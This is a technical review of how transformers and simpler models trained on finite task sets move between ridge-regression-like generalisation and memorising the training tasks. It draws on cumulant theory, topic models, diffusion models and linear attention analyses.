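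At degrees 5 and 7, terms appear that contain two and three of the yᵢ, and their coefficients depend on the higher cumulants of the training tasks. Turnbull and Simon prove that the full skewness first enters at degree 5 and the full kurtosis at degree 7, with each further cumulant two degrees later. (Averages over parts of a cumulant can enter earlier. If the tasks are lopsided, for instance, a term with Σᵢ yᵢ² appears at degree 3.)

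With two stored tasks and a long prompt, the finite-set estimate jumps from −0.5 to 1.5 as the true task passes 0.5. The degree-1 part of this estimate is the constant 0.5. Adding the degree-3 part gives approximately the straight line on which the estimate equals the true task, which would be perfect generalisation. The higher-degree terms turn this line into the jump.

With an infinitely long prompt, the bending would not improve predictions further in training, because the line already passes through both stored tasks. At finite L, the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is a noisy estimate, and moving it towards the nearest stored task removes some of the noise. The coefficients of the higher terms therefore shrink as L grows, in proportion to 1/L for those that depend on the tasks.

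"Truncation" here means the best approximation, on average over the training prompts, by a polynomial of limited degree. Cutting off a Taylor series gives different and worse coefficients. In one case from Turnbull and Simon, with two dimensions and six examples, the degree-3 coefficient in the Taylor series for ridge regression is 43% too large.

The derivation also shows that the number of tasks affects these machines through the statistics of the task set. With more tasks, the higher cumulants shrink, and so do the components that pull predictions towards stored tasks. The covariance also gets closer to that of the generating prior. With d tasks or fewer, the tasks do not vary in some directions, and the degree-3 part recovers nothing in those directions. A later section compares the number of tasks with other measures of task variety.

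### How much of ridge regression is shared

On average, the degree-3 part recovers only L/(L + d + 1) of the task, which is 16/25 = 0.64 for sixteen examples in eight dimensions. The denominator comes from choosing the best constant multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Dividing this sum by L would be right on average, but the sum also contains random contributions from the other directions, and a smaller multiple reduces the error they cause. Strictly, the noise variance belongs in the denominator too, which lowers the figure to 0.63.

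A further term at degree 5 also helps on new tasks. It contains only one yᵢ and makes a first correction for unevenly spread inputs. Turnbull and Simon calculate its contribution as

L(d + 1)/((L + d + 1)(L + d + 3)) = 144/675 ≈ 0.21,

for a total of about 0.85. Both predictors contain it, but a kernel machine learns it late. If the training tasks have skewness, harmful terms of degree 5 compete with it.

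These numbers are too low for the transformers in the earlier sections. At L = 16, d = 8 and σ² = 0.25, the degree-3 predictor leaves 37% of the signal unexplained, a squared error of 2.9 on top of the noise. A rough calculation for ridge regression gives 0.26. Adding the degree-5 term would still leave an error more than four times that of ridge regression. Panwar and colleagues compared transformers with ridge regression and found that they come much closer to it than this.

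Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks that learn features pick up the helpful degree-5 term earlier than a kernel would, at least when the tasks have little skewness. Transformers would also have to learn many more corrections of this kind. Ridge regression as a degree-3 truncation is therefore a good description for very long prompts (96% of the task for 96 examples in three dimensions) but a rough one for the prompts in most experiments.

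### Learning curves in three phases

The first test used kernel regression with 16 tasks in five dimensions and seven examples per prompt. In the theory, the three phases described earlier correspond to degree 1 (the mean task), degree 3 (close to ridge regression) and the higher degrees (the finite-set predictor). Predicted training-task error falls throughout, but predicted new-task error rises again in the last phase. The measured errors follow the predicted curves closely up to 50,000 training sequences, the most that Turnbull and Simon could fit. The rise in new-task error lies far beyond that point, on predicted curves that they extend to 10¹² sequences.

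In this experiment, Turnbull and Simon rescaled the inputs in each prompt so that XᵀX was exactly proportional to the identity. This favours the theory because it removes the main difference between ridge regression and its degree-3 part.

To reach the last phase, they switched to random-feature networks, the simple networks with fixed internal features mentioned earlier. These approximate a kernel machine but can train on a stream of new data. With eight tasks in four dimensions and five examples per prompt, the network learned the degree-3 part between about 10⁵ and 10⁶ sequences. Its new-task error was lowest once it had finished learning that part, and began to rise after about 10⁷ sequences, as the degree-5 part grew. The run used more than three billion sequences. It is the clearest evidence for the mechanism, since it shows transient generalization in a network that can't form new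 features and so can't build one circuit for each predictor. (A later section covers the evidence for separate circuits in transformers.)

The earlier sweep over the number of tasks shows only how good the degree-3 solution is at each M. It could not have shown a network that generalised and later memorised, because Turnbull and Simon stopped each run once its new-task loss came within 0.01 of the predicted degree-3 optimum. They stopped there because learning the degree-5 part would have taken at least a hundred times as much data. They also made the inputs smaller than in their general set-up, with a variance of 1/32 in each direction, so that the signal was only as strong as the noise. They write that this setting best portrayed the theory. By a rough calculation, the degree-3 predictor explains about 47% of the signal in this setting and ridge regression about 57%, compared with 63% and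 97% at the noise level of the transformer experiments.

### Four tasks in three dimensions

If generalising depends only on the mean and covariance of the tasks, a few tasks with the right mean and covariance should be enough. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four tasks in three dimensions, adjusted to have zero mean and identity covariance. Four vectors can meet both conditions only if they form the corners of a regular tetrahedron centred on the origin. Each prompt had 96 examples.

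The random-feature network began to learn the degree-3 part after about a million sequences and then did almost perfectly on new tasks. It still showed no sign of memorizing the four tasks when training stopped after 3.2 million steps of 256 sequences each, or about 8 × 10⁸ sequences.

This was a single run, but it refutes the idea that generalising to new tasks always takes many training tasks. It gives little reason to expect a transformer to behave the same way with four tasks. Fixed features are especially slow at learning from higher cumulants. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) found, on a related problem, that random features need far more data than ordinary neural networks to use cumulants of order four and above. The long prompts also make the gain from memorising very small. Turnbull and Simon expect that even this network would memorise the tasks if training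 continued forever.

### Transformers trained on tasks without kurtosis

Turnbull and Simon tested the cumulant account directly by training 12-layer transformers on the original regression problem. They changed the higher cumulants of the training tasks but kept the number of tasks at 256. Every task set had a mean of exactly zero and identity covariance.

For the first set, they drew the tasks from a Gaussian and left the higher cumulants as they were. For the other two, they took 128 vectors together with their negatives, which makes every odd cumulant zero, including skewness. They then adjusted the vectors numerically until the kurtosis fell to 30% of its original value in one set and almost to zero in the other. The table gives the overall size of each cumulant, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

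| Training tasks | Skewness | Kurtosis | New-task behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian draws | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Approaches ridge regression, then leaves it first |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | 0 | 2.39 | Approaches ridge regression, then leaves it later |
| Symmetric, almost no kurtosis | 0 | at most 0.002 | Stays near ridge regression until training ends |

The theory predicts this order. In a symmetric set, the first harmful term is the degree-7 term with the kurtosis, and without it the machine has to learn from still higher cumulants. The number of tasks and the amount of data per task were the same in all three cases, so they can't explain the result. Turnbull and Simon also plot the finite-set predictor for each set, and the small differences between these predictors don't explain why the networks depart from ridge regression at different times.

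The comparison between the two symmetric sets is cleaner, because the Gaussian set also has skewness. But the numerical adjustment penalised the sixth cumulant too, so kurtosis may not be the only statistic responsible. Training was also fairly short, at 300,000 steps of 64 sequences, or 19 million sequences, about a seventh of the total in Raventós and colleagues' main runs. With more training, the network trained on the set without kurtosis might have moved away from ridge regression, and the theory implies that it eventually would.

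The result fits poorly with a complexity penalty based on compressed file size, discussed in the previous section. A symmetric set is easier to compress because half of its vectors are the negatives of the other half, so if only that penalty mattered, the network should have memorized the symmetric set sooner.

### Order by degree or by cumulant

The transformer experiment shows that higher cumulants of the tasks affect when a network moves to the finite-set predictor, but not that transformers learn polynomials in order of degree. The proof links these two ideas only for machines with fixed features. According to *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), the same distinction applies to image classifiers, where learning simple statistics of the data first and learning simple functions first are related, but neither directly implies the other.

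Learning in order of cumulant fits the transformers' behavior better. If a network learned everything that depends on the mean and covariance of the tasks before anything that depends on higher cumulants, it would reach full ridge regression, with a slightly different mean and covariance, rather than only the degree-3 part. That would explain how closely transformers match ridge regression and why the kurtosis affects when they stop matching it. But no one has derived this order for a transformer, and the match with ridge regression was known in advance.

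Other kinds of network learn low-order statistics first. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested networks on artificial data that matched their training data only in its low-order statistics. The networks did well on this data early in training and later lost the ability, much as regression transformers do with new tasks. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found a similar order in transformers trained on natural language. Prediction error from interactions among few tokens levelled off while the networks were still learning interactions among many. The parallel is only suggestive, because the statistics in these studies describe the input data, whereas in regression they describe hidden task vectors that the network has to infer.

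The theory has gaps even for kernels. Turnbull and Simon have not proved that their method of finding the eigenfunctions works in general, though it agrees with numerical results for four kernels. The formulas for learning curves fail when the tasks have one dimension. The analysis also assumes Gaussian inputs and a linear problem, and Turnbull and Simon say they do not attempt to show that in-context learning works this way in general.

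### The same puzzle in image generation

A similar puzzle arises with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The denoiser with the lowest possible training loss averages the training images, weighting each by how well it fits the noisy input, just as the finite-set predictor averages tasks. This denoiser would reproduce the training images, but large diffusion models mostly produce new ones.

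Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that diffusion models learn to generate good images before they memorize their training set. They reproduced this with a random-features model, which learns each part of the solution in a time inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Turnbull and Simon's kernel machines have the same mechanism, which shows that the account doesn't depend on anything specific to in-context regression. Bonnaire and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain number of training images, a model lacks the capacity to memorize them however long it trains. Turnbull and Simon's theory has no such limit.

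The order of learning is similar too. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a denoiser on small photographs. For about the first thousand steps, it did as well on random Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance as on real ones, so it was using only those two statistics. For a simpler denoiser, they proved that the data needed to learn from the covariance grows in proportion to the dimension, while the data needed to learn from the fourth cumulant grows at least as fast as the cube of the dimension. This gap disappears when the two statistics share a correlated structure, so how slowly the fourth cumulant is learned depends on how it relates to the covariance.

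In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) argue that stopping training early largely explains why diffusion models don't memorize, but that what they learn before they would start memorizing is still an open question. They tested whether a model learns to remove strong noise before weak noise and found no meaningful pattern.

Turnbull and Simon answer that question for regression, but their answer relies on the generating prior being Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution of tasks has no structure beyond its mean and covariance, so anything a network could learn from the higher cumulants of its training tasks reflects only which M tasks the experimenter happened to draw. Real photographs, by contrast, have a lot of higher-order structure, so a denoiser that knows only their mean and covariance can't produce realistic ones. If the tasks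 came from a strongly non-Gaussian distribution, a learner that stopped at the mean and covariance would still end up near a form of ridge regression, but this would no longer be the best predictor for new tasks.

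## How much data does it take to learn the task set?

The random-feature network of Turnbull and Simon trained on about ten million sequences before its error on new tasks began to rise, even though its eight tasks in four dimensions amount to only 32 numbers. Networks with fixed features learn slowly, so this figure doesn't measure how much data the problem itself requires. Cagnetta and Christensen calculate that requirement for a simpler problem than regression. They count the numbers a learner must estimate to use each predictor, work out how many training documents that takes, and compare the results with trained transformers.

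### Topics instead of regression vectors

In their random topic model, a task is a topic, a fixed probability distribution over a vocabulary of V words. Before training, they draw M topics uniformly from all such distributions. To make each of the N documents in the corpus, they pick one of the M topics at random and draw L words from it independently, so word order carries no information. This is the urn problem that Wurgaft and colleagues described with three fitted numbers, except that words replace the coloured balls.

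The network predicts each word from the ones before it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Let C(a) be the number of times word a has occurred among the first t words, and pᵢ(a) its probability in topic i. The finite-set predictor gives word a the probability

q(a) = Σᵢ γᵢpᵢ(a), with γᵢ ∝ Π_b pᵢ(b)^C(b).

As in regression, this is an average over the stored tasks, weighted by how well each one explains the prompt. The generating prior is now the uniform distribution over all possible topics, and its posterior mean is

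r(a) = (C(a) + 1)/(t + V).

Statisticians call this rule add-one smoothing. It corresponds to ridge regression because it doesn't use the M topics and it pulls the observed frequencies towards the prior mean, less strongly as the document gets longer.

Suppose the vocabulary has two words, and two stored topics give the first word probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. If that word appears 20 times in the first 40 words, the first topic is 230 times as likely as the second, and the finite-set predictor assigns the word a probability of 0.302. Add-one smoothing gives 21/42 = 0.5.

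### The size of the task set

The V probabilities of a topic add up to one, so V − 1 of them are free, and the whole task set has M(V − 1) free parameters. To find how fast any learner could learn them, Cagnetta and Christensen analyse an ideal Bayesian learner that knows M, V and the generating prior but not the topics. After N documents, it has a posterior distribution over possible task sets and predicts by averaging the finite-set predictors for all of these sets. No method that uses the same documents has a lower loss when averaged over the draw of the topics.

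This learner does worse than a finite-set predictor that has the true topics. Write I(N) for the information, in nats, that N documents contain about the task set. Summed over the L positions of a new document, the learner's excess loss is exactly

I(N + 1) − I(N),

which is what the new document would add to its knowledge of the topics. A classical theorem by Clarke and Barron gives I(N) = ½M(V − 1) log N plus a constant and a vanishing remainder. The reason is that N documents determine each parameter to within about 1/√N, and narrowing a parameter down that far takes log √N = ½ log N nats. One more document raises log N by about 1/N, so the excess loss per word is approximately

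M(V − 1)/(2NL).

Cagnetta and Christensen prove this for fixed M, V and L as N grows without limit. They show that extra documents never increase the learner's excess loss. The last step of the proof needs this because a remainder that vanishes as N grows could still jump from one document to the next. The documents carry no topic labels, so they must be long enough to determine the topics. With a vocabulary of 32 words and up to 528 topics, five words per document are enough.

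We can check the formula by supposing that the documents are already sorted by topic. Each topic then has about NL/M words. Estimating V − 1 free probabilities from n words adds about (V − 1)/2n to the loss, and substituting NL/M for n gives the same result as the formula. To leading order, then, the lack of topic labels doesn't increase the loss.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, derive a more general version that doesn't require independent words. They divide the reducible error of the best possible learner into two parts. The first is the information about whatever all the documents share, divided by the total number of words in the corpus. The second concerns only the current document, and is at most (log M)/L if the document comes from one of M known sources. A larger corpus therefore reduces the error from having to learn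 the sources, but not the error from having to recognise which one the current document came from.

### The size of the smoothing rule

Add-one smoothing has no free parameters, but a network has to learn the formula from data. Cagnetta and Christensen treat it as one member of a family of rules that multiply the counts by a V × V matrix, add a constant for each word, and rescale the results to sum to one. A learner that fits such a rule must estimate about V² parameters, so its excess loss over add-one smoothing is about V²/(2NL). The number of topics doesn't appear in this expression.

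They compare this cost with G, the average loss that add-one smoothing saves over a uniform guess of 1/V for every word. The rule is worth having once the cost is smaller than G, which happens when

N > V²/(2LG).

G is close to zero in very short documents, because the rule gains only from words that repeat. In long documents, G approaches about 0.42 nats if the vocabulary is large.

This half of the theory is less secure than the other. Cagnetta and Christensen prove how much data a well-behaved fit of a smooth family needs, under conditions they list, but they say they have no proof for a trained transformer. The result depends heavily on the choice of family. If the family contained only linear rules that treat all words alike, the learner would have to estimate two numbers instead of V². A transformer has separate weights for each word and isn't forced to treat words alike, so V² is a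 reasonable guess, but it needs support from experiments.

The number of topics does matter in one way. A mixture of M topics can vary in at most M − 1 independent directions, while the predictions of add-one smoothing can vary in V − 1. So with fewer than V topics, a network that follows the best predictor for its training topics can't match add-one smoothing on every prompt. This resembles the change in linear attention when M passes d.

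### Which predictor comes first

The task set becomes learnable at around N = MV/L documents, when the corpus contains about one word per free parameter. This is 2GM/V times as many documents as learning add-one smoothing requires. The model should therefore learn the smoothing rule first when M is well above V/(2G), and the range of corpus sizes over which it uses that rule should widen in proportion to M.

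For V = 32 and L = 128, the exact formulas give G = 0.23 nats, which puts the dividing line at 69 topics.

| Topics M | Free parameters | Documents to learn the topics | Documents to learn add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 496 | 4 | 17 |
| 69 | 2,139 | 17 | 17 |
| 512 | 15,872 | 128 | 17 |
| 4,096 | 126,976 | 1,024 | 17 |

With 16 topics, a network should learn the finite-set predictor directly. With 512, it should resemble add-one smoothing between roughly 17 and 128 documents.

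These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates. In a corpus of 128 documents, about 78% of the 512 topics never occur, so no learner could find them. The formula for the excess loss holds for large N, and 128 documents are too few. It gives 62/N here, or 0.48 nats at N = 128, but even a uniform guess is only about 0.36 nats worse than the finite-set predictor.

The ideal learner never does that badly, because it starts with the generating prior. Even with no training documents, it uses add-one smoothing, and its loss on the training topics is about 0.13 nats higher than the finite-set predictor's. The term 62/N doesn't fall below 0.13 until there are about 500 documents. By this reckoning, most of the move to the finite-set predictor should happen at several times as many documents as the table suggests.

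The two scales thus apply to different learners. One starts with add-one smoothing and must learn the topics, while the other must learn add-one smoothing itself. A network could plausibly go through both stages in turn, but the theory doesn't describe a single learner that does.

### Transformers trained on topics

Cagnetta and Christensen tested the scales on transformers with one layer, one attention head, no information about word positions, and between 50,000 and three million weights. Each network made repeated passes over a fixed corpus of N documents. This can lead a network to memorize individual documents, so they used early stopping, keeping the version with the lowest loss on 32,768 fresh documents from the training topics. They chose the width, batch size, learning rate and training time separately for each combination of V, M, L and N, without using documents from new topics.

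For twelve combinations of V and M, they rescaled the loss on the training topics so that a uniform guess scores 1 and the finite-set predictor scores 0. The curves are far apart when plotted against N, but they fall on a single curve when plotted against NL/(MV), the number of training words per parameter. The rescaled loss declines in inverse proportion to NL/(MV), which matches the formula. Curves for documents of 128, 256 and 512 words also coincide, and neither axis includes a fitted constant.

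The loss on new topics first falls independently of M, then rises steeply around N = MV/L. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the network will inevitably switch to the finite-set predictor as the corpus grows, unless something constrains it. With 64 words and 32 topics, the network matches the finite-set predictor on training topics and does worse than a uniform guess on new ones. With 8,192 topics, it follows add-one smoothing on both training and new topics.

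The test of the scale for add-one smoothing used the version of each network with the lowest loss on new topics. The early parts of these curves coincide for different V, M and L when the number of training words is divided by V²/G. Because the versions were selected using new topics, this shows that the network found a good solution at some point in training, but ordinary early stopping might not have kept it.

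The decline in inverse proportion to the data is weak evidence by itself, since most methods that estimate a fixed number of parameters show it. The dependence on the product MV and the early fall that doesn't depend on M are stronger evidence. The collapse onto one curve supports the form of the scales but not their exact values, because the curves would still coincide if every network needed, say, three times as much data. Each point also represents the best network for that corpus, and the best width grew with M, so a single network of fixed size might behave differently.

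### Comparison with spectral methods

Spectral methods are the classical way to learn such models. When M is at most V, they start by counting how often each pair of words occurs together in a document. The top eigenvectors of the resulting V × V matrix span the topics. Those that distinguish the topics have eigenvalues of about 1/(MV), while the random error from N pairs is about 1/√(VN). The eigenvalues exceed the error only when N is greater than about M²V. When there are more topics than words, pairs aren't enough, and methods that use groups of four words need about M²V² samples.

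Doubling the number of topics therefore quadruples the data this method needs, but only doubles the data the transformers and the ideal learner need. We can compare only how these requirements grow with M, because the spectral analysis counts independent groups of words instead of whole documents. Its criterion for when a topic stands out is heuristic, though simulations of the pair matrix agree with it. Still, the transformers evidently extract more information from each document than this use of pair frequencies would.

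In *Meta-learning for mixed linear regression*, Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020) present a method for recovering M regression vectors from many small data sets, each generated by one of the vectors. The first step finds the space that the vectors span. It takes about dM² examples in total, which again grows with the square of M. They leave open whether that many are necessary.

### A count for linear regression

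M regression vectors in d dimensions contain Md numbers, and each training sequence supplies L targets. By analogy with the topic model, the task set should become learnable at about N = Md/L sequences, and the best learner should have an excess squared error of around Mdσ²/(NL). Kong and colleagues derive part of this extrapolation. They show that when tasks are equally common, about Md examples in total, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the final, accurate estimate of the vectors, and they describe this amount as information-theoretically necessary.

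For ridge regression, the nearest equivalent of the V² count comes from linear attention. The model of Lu and colleagues has about d² weights and needs about d² training sequences, each scored on one prediction. Without regularisation, its error peaks when the number of sequences equals the number of weights. They also found a peak in transformers with ordinary attention, at a number of sequences that grows in proportion to d². *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) finds that a related model, trained on new sequences at every step, needs about d sequences of about d examples each, which is again about d² examples. The d² count excludes the data needed to learn ridge regression's correction for unevenly spread inputs, which a single layer of linear attention does not make.

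Taken at face value, the counts imply that ridge regression comes first whenever M is well above d, but they are far too small to predict when transformers switch. For 2¹⁵ tasks in eight dimensions with 16 examples, Md/L is 16,384 sequences. The base model of Raventós and colleagues saw that many in the first 64 of its 500,000 steps, and it was still close to ridge regression at the end of training. In the experiments of Carroll and colleagues, the count for 128 tasks is 64 sequences, but the network's loss on new tasks kept falling for 15 million sequences.

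The two also scale differently with M. The count grows in proportion to M, whereas the step at which the small model of Raventós and colleagues began to move away from ridge regression grew only as M^0.47.

One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the experiments measure different things. In the topic experiments, N is the number of distinct documents, and training can reuse each document as often as is helpful. In the regression experiments, every training step uses new sequences, so the number of sequences also measures training time. The sequences seen so far may contain enough information to determine the tasks long before the network has learned a method that uses it. The experiments also differ in what it means for a method to appear first, since add-one smoothing appears in smaller corpora and ridge regression appears earlier in a single run. Cagnetta and Christensen leave the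 course of training as an open problem. Training regression networks on fixed collections of sequences, with early stopping, would show how much of the discrepancy comes from these differences in measurement.

The regression problem may also be harder to specialise to, because the network has to compute products of numbers in the prompt before it can compute a task's log-likelihood. For a topic, the log-likelihood is a weighted sum of word counts.

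### Storing topics and storing documents

Cagnetta and Christensen object to calling the finite-set predictor "memorizing", because the predictor stores the M topics and not the N documents. In the example with 512 topics, the corpus of 12,800 documents contains 1.6 million words, but the predictor stores only 15,872 numbers. That count would be the same if the corpus were a thousand times larger. As in regression, the finite-set predictor is also the best predictor for new prompts drawn from the tasks it stores.

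They call the predictor "specialised" instead, after a standard model in neural network theory. In that model, a student network learns from a teacher network's outputs, and the student's hidden units specialise when each lines up with one of the teacher's units. Lu and colleagues make a similar distinction by calling good performance on new prompts from the training tasks "in-distribution generalization", but they also describe a network that does well only on those tasks as memorizing them.

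The older name is reasonable if we treat the topics as the sample. The experimenter drew M of them from the generating prior, and a network that learns their accidental features does worse on the next topic drawn, much as an overfitted model does worse on its next data point. The finite-set predictor generalises from documents to topics, but not from topics to the distribution that produced them.

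## What matters about the tasks besides their number?

Most of the experiments so far drew every training task from the same Gaussian, so increasing M also covered the space of possible tasks more evenly. The results can't separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of their coverage. A network might learn less about new tasks from a thousand nearly identical ones than from ten that point in different directions. Linear attention is a good place to start because theorists can calculate how its errors depend on the training tasks.

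### What linear attention can store

Lu and colleagues study a single layer of attention without the normalisation step that makes ordinary attention nonlinear. They remove the weights that don't help with regression, which leaves a task estimate of the form

ŵ = Au + sb, with u = (d/L) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and s = (1/L) Σᵢ yᵢ².

Training sets the matrix A and the vector b. The inputs have variance 1/d in each direction, so u equals the hidden task w on average, and the targets have variance of about 1 before noise. The number s is about the same in every prompt, so b works as a fixed guess, such as the mean of the training tasks.

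With unlimited training sequences, we can work out the best A directly. Let R be the average of wwᵀ over the M training tasks. Along each of its eigenvectors, the eigenvalue r is the tasks' average squared component in that direction. The random error in u has a variance of about q = (1 + σ²)d/L in every direction. Leaving b aside, the best choice for large d is

A = R(R + qI)⁻¹,

so the estimate keeps a share r/(r + q) of u in each direction. Longer prompts make q smaller and bring this share closer to one. But if no training task has a component in some direction, then r = 0 and the estimate is zero there, however long the prompt.

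Suppose there are two dimensions and two stored tasks, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a very long prompt comes from the new task (0.3, 0.8). The finite-set predictor returns the nearest stored task, (1, 0). Ridge regression returns (0.3, 0.8). Linear attention returns (0.3, 0), which is correct along the line through the stored tasks and zero in the other direction.

Linear attention therefore memorizes tasks in a weaker sense than a transformer does. It can store their mean and how much they vary in each direction, but not the individual tasks. In the polynomial account discussed earlier, its prediction has degree three, so it lacks the higher-degree terms that pull estimates towards stored tasks.

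### The transition at M = d

As a measure of task generalization, Lu and colleagues use the difference between new-task loss and training-task loss. They let d, L, M and N grow together, with L/d, M/d and N/d² fixed. When L/d and N/d² are both large, the difference is

(1 − M/d) × [1 + (σ²/(1 + σ²)) × Ld/N] for M < d,

and zero for M > d. (The paper's version of this formula has N/(Ld) in place of Ld/N, but its general expression for the error leads to Ld/N.)

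The factor 1 − M/d is the share of a new task's variance that lies outside the space spanned by the training tasks. When M = d/2, that share is half for a typical new task, and linear attention can't recover it. The Ld/N term arises because noise in a finite training set leaves random weights in the directions the tasks don't cover. When prompts and training data are more limited, the difference has no sharp corner at M = d and falls in proportion to d/M for large M.

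On the same measure, the finite-set predictor improves far more slowly. By a rough calculation, with a thousand stored tasks in a hundred dimensions, its error on long prompts from new tasks is still about 1.3, while always guessing zero would give an error of 1. A thousand tasks are ten times as many as linear attention needs to cover every direction.

Lu and colleagues also trained a nonlinear transformer with two blocks of ordinary attention in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. In all three cases, the difference between its losses depended on M/d in much the same way and came close to zero somewhat before M = d. They suggest that the stronger architecture may need fewer tasks.

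This result needn't conflict with that of Raventós and colleagues, whose base model had a threshold of about two thousand times d, because the experiments measure different things. The network in 20 dimensions trained on only 4,000 sequences, reused many times. A small difference between its losses shows that it hadn't specialised to its tasks on that amount of data, but not what it would do with millions of new sequences from the same tasks. In the experiments of Carroll and colleagues, specialisation often came only after that many. Once the tasks cover every direction, a solution like ridge regression fits all of them, but a transformer can still move away from that solution later.

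### Can linear attention lose the ability to generalise?

Turnbull and Simon conclude that linear attention can't show transient generalization. Yet Bai and Huang's linear attention model gets worse on new tasks during training when it has few tasks to learn from. Overfitting is the obvious explanation, and we can check this using the details of their model.

Bai and Huang use ten dimensions and prompts of 100 noiseless examples. Their model has 110 trainable weights, all of which start at zero. Every training prompt has its own task, so M and N are the same number, which they call task diversity. With 100 training prompts, the new-task loss falls throughout training. With ten, the new-task loss rises while the training loss falls almost to zero.

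Ten prompts give only ten targets, because the model makes one prediction per prompt. A model with 110 weights can match ten targets in many ways, most of which depend on coincidences in those prompts. The exact solution splits the weights into independent directions that each converge at their own rate, and ten prompts can constrain at most ten of these directions.

To test whether the small number of tasks also contributes, we can keep ten tasks and assume unlimited new prompts from them. The formula for A then applies with q = 0.1. During training, the share of u that the estimate keeps in each direction rises steadily from zero to r/(r + q). The best share for new tasks is 1/(1 + q), or 0.91. The share can exceed this value in directions where the training tasks happen to vary more than usual, but the extra error in such a direction is at most q²/(1 + q), or 0.9% of the signal's variance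 there. The vector b could also raise the loss early in training, when the model mostly predicts the mean task. For ten tasks, the increase would be about a tenth of the signal's variance, and most of it would disappear once the model had learned A.

So finite data does explain the difference. With enough prompts from the same ten tasks, the new-task loss would end well below its starting value. The rise that Bai and Huang found is ordinary overfitting to particular prompts, while Turnbull and Simon describe a model moving towards the finite-set predictor. More prompts from the same tasks would fix the linear model's overfitting, but they make a transformer trained on fewer tasks than the task-diversity threshold worse on new tasks.

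### Tasks that share a few directions

If coverage is what matters, a linear model should handle new kinds of task as long as they are combinations of the old ones. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, using tasks from several low-dimensional subspaces. In their main experiments, each training task lies in one of two orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. The test tasks lie in a third subspace, at an angle θ between the two. At θ = 45°, every test task is an equal mixture of one task from each training subspace, and no training task is such a mixture.

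They prove that, when prompts are very long, the best linear attention model makes no error on such tasks beyond the noise. The proof covers any number of subspaces and any combination of them. If the test tasks tilt by an angle θ out of the ten dimensions that the training tasks span, the error grows in proportion to sin²θ, and no amount of extra context removes it.

Both results follow from the formula for A. A mixture of two subspaces has the same covariance, up to scale, as a Gaussian spread over all ten dimensions. Linear attention uses only the mean and covariance, so it can't represent the fact that every training task lies in one subspace or the other.

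The GPT-2 model that Kwon and colleagues trained on the same problem is more informative, because a transformer might have learned that there were two subspaces. The optimal predictor for the training distribution would infer which subspace a prompt came from. Given a long prompt from a task at 45°, it would converge on one subspace and miss half of the task's variance. But the transformer's error approached zero at every angle between the two subspaces, and outside their span it grew with the angle, much as the theory for linear attention predicts. The network predicted as if tasks could lie anywhere in the ten dimensions, although its training distribution gave almost all of that space probability zero.

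Learning the two subspaces would have helped the network little, because the prompts had 150 noiseless examples, more than enough to recover a task without knowing its subspace. Shorter or noisier prompts would make a stronger test, because knowing the subspaces would then improve the network's predictions.

Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern for nonlinear functions. A transformer trained on multiples of three separate cosine waves also did well on sums of them, but one trained on a single wave did not. They conclude that in-context learning appears to work outside the training distribution only because the test tasks lie in the span of the training tasks.

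They also show that shared structure speeds up learning. When two subspaces overlap, the shared directions occur in more of the training tasks, so linear attention learns them first and then learns the rest quickly. In their approximation, this shortens the slow initial phase by at most 17%, a maximum reached when about a sixth of the directions are shared.

### Tasks that vary unevenly

Training tasks can cover a direction to varying degrees. With q = 0.1, linear attention loses 0.8% of a new task's variance in a direction where the training tasks have variance 1, 25% where they have variance 0.1, and 83% where they have variance 0.01. Its error on new tasks therefore depends on whether those tasks vary most in the directions where the training tasks did.

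*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* derives an exact formula for this dependence when the training and test tasks have different covariances and the data are limited. One part of the error depends on how well the two covariances are aligned. In each direction, the test tasks' variance is multiplied by a penalty that is larger where the training tasks vary less, and the results are averaged over all directions. The penalty also depends on M, N, the prompt length and the noise, because these limit how well the model can learn the training covariance.

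According to this theory, more training tasks don't always help. When the test tasks lie in the directions where the training tasks vary most, the error falls as training tasks are added. When they lie in the weakest directions, the error can fall and then rise, or rise throughout. The error probably rises because a larger set of tasks is harder to fit, which leaves more random error in the learned weights. Better coverage outweighs this in the strong directions, but the weak ones have too little signal for extra tasks to help much.

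Training on the distribution the model will face later also isn't always best. In one calculation with a hundred dimensions, the variance of the test tasks fell off as a power law from one direction to the next. With few training tasks, a model did better if the variance of those tasks fell off more steeply, which concentrated them on the directions that mattered most. The advantage shrank as the number of training tasks grew, and concentrating them too much made the model worse.

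In a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, the alignment measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's error across a range of test covariances, with the training covariance fixed. But a much simpler measure, which uses the inverse of the training covariance and ignores the limits of finite data, reached 0.96, so the experiment is good evidence that alignment matters in a transformer but only weak evidence for the exact formula. All the test covariances had the same principal directions as the training covariance, so the experiment didn't test what happens when these directions rotate.

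### Why d is not a universal number

The comparison of M with d depends on how a model represents its inputs. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studies tasks where the target is a fixed nonlinear function of w·x plus noise, and w comes from a finite pool of M vectors. It compares two models built on linear attention. The kernel learner expands each input into D fixed nonlinear features and then applies linear attention. The feature learner applies linear attention to the original inputs and passes the result through a learned nonlinear function.

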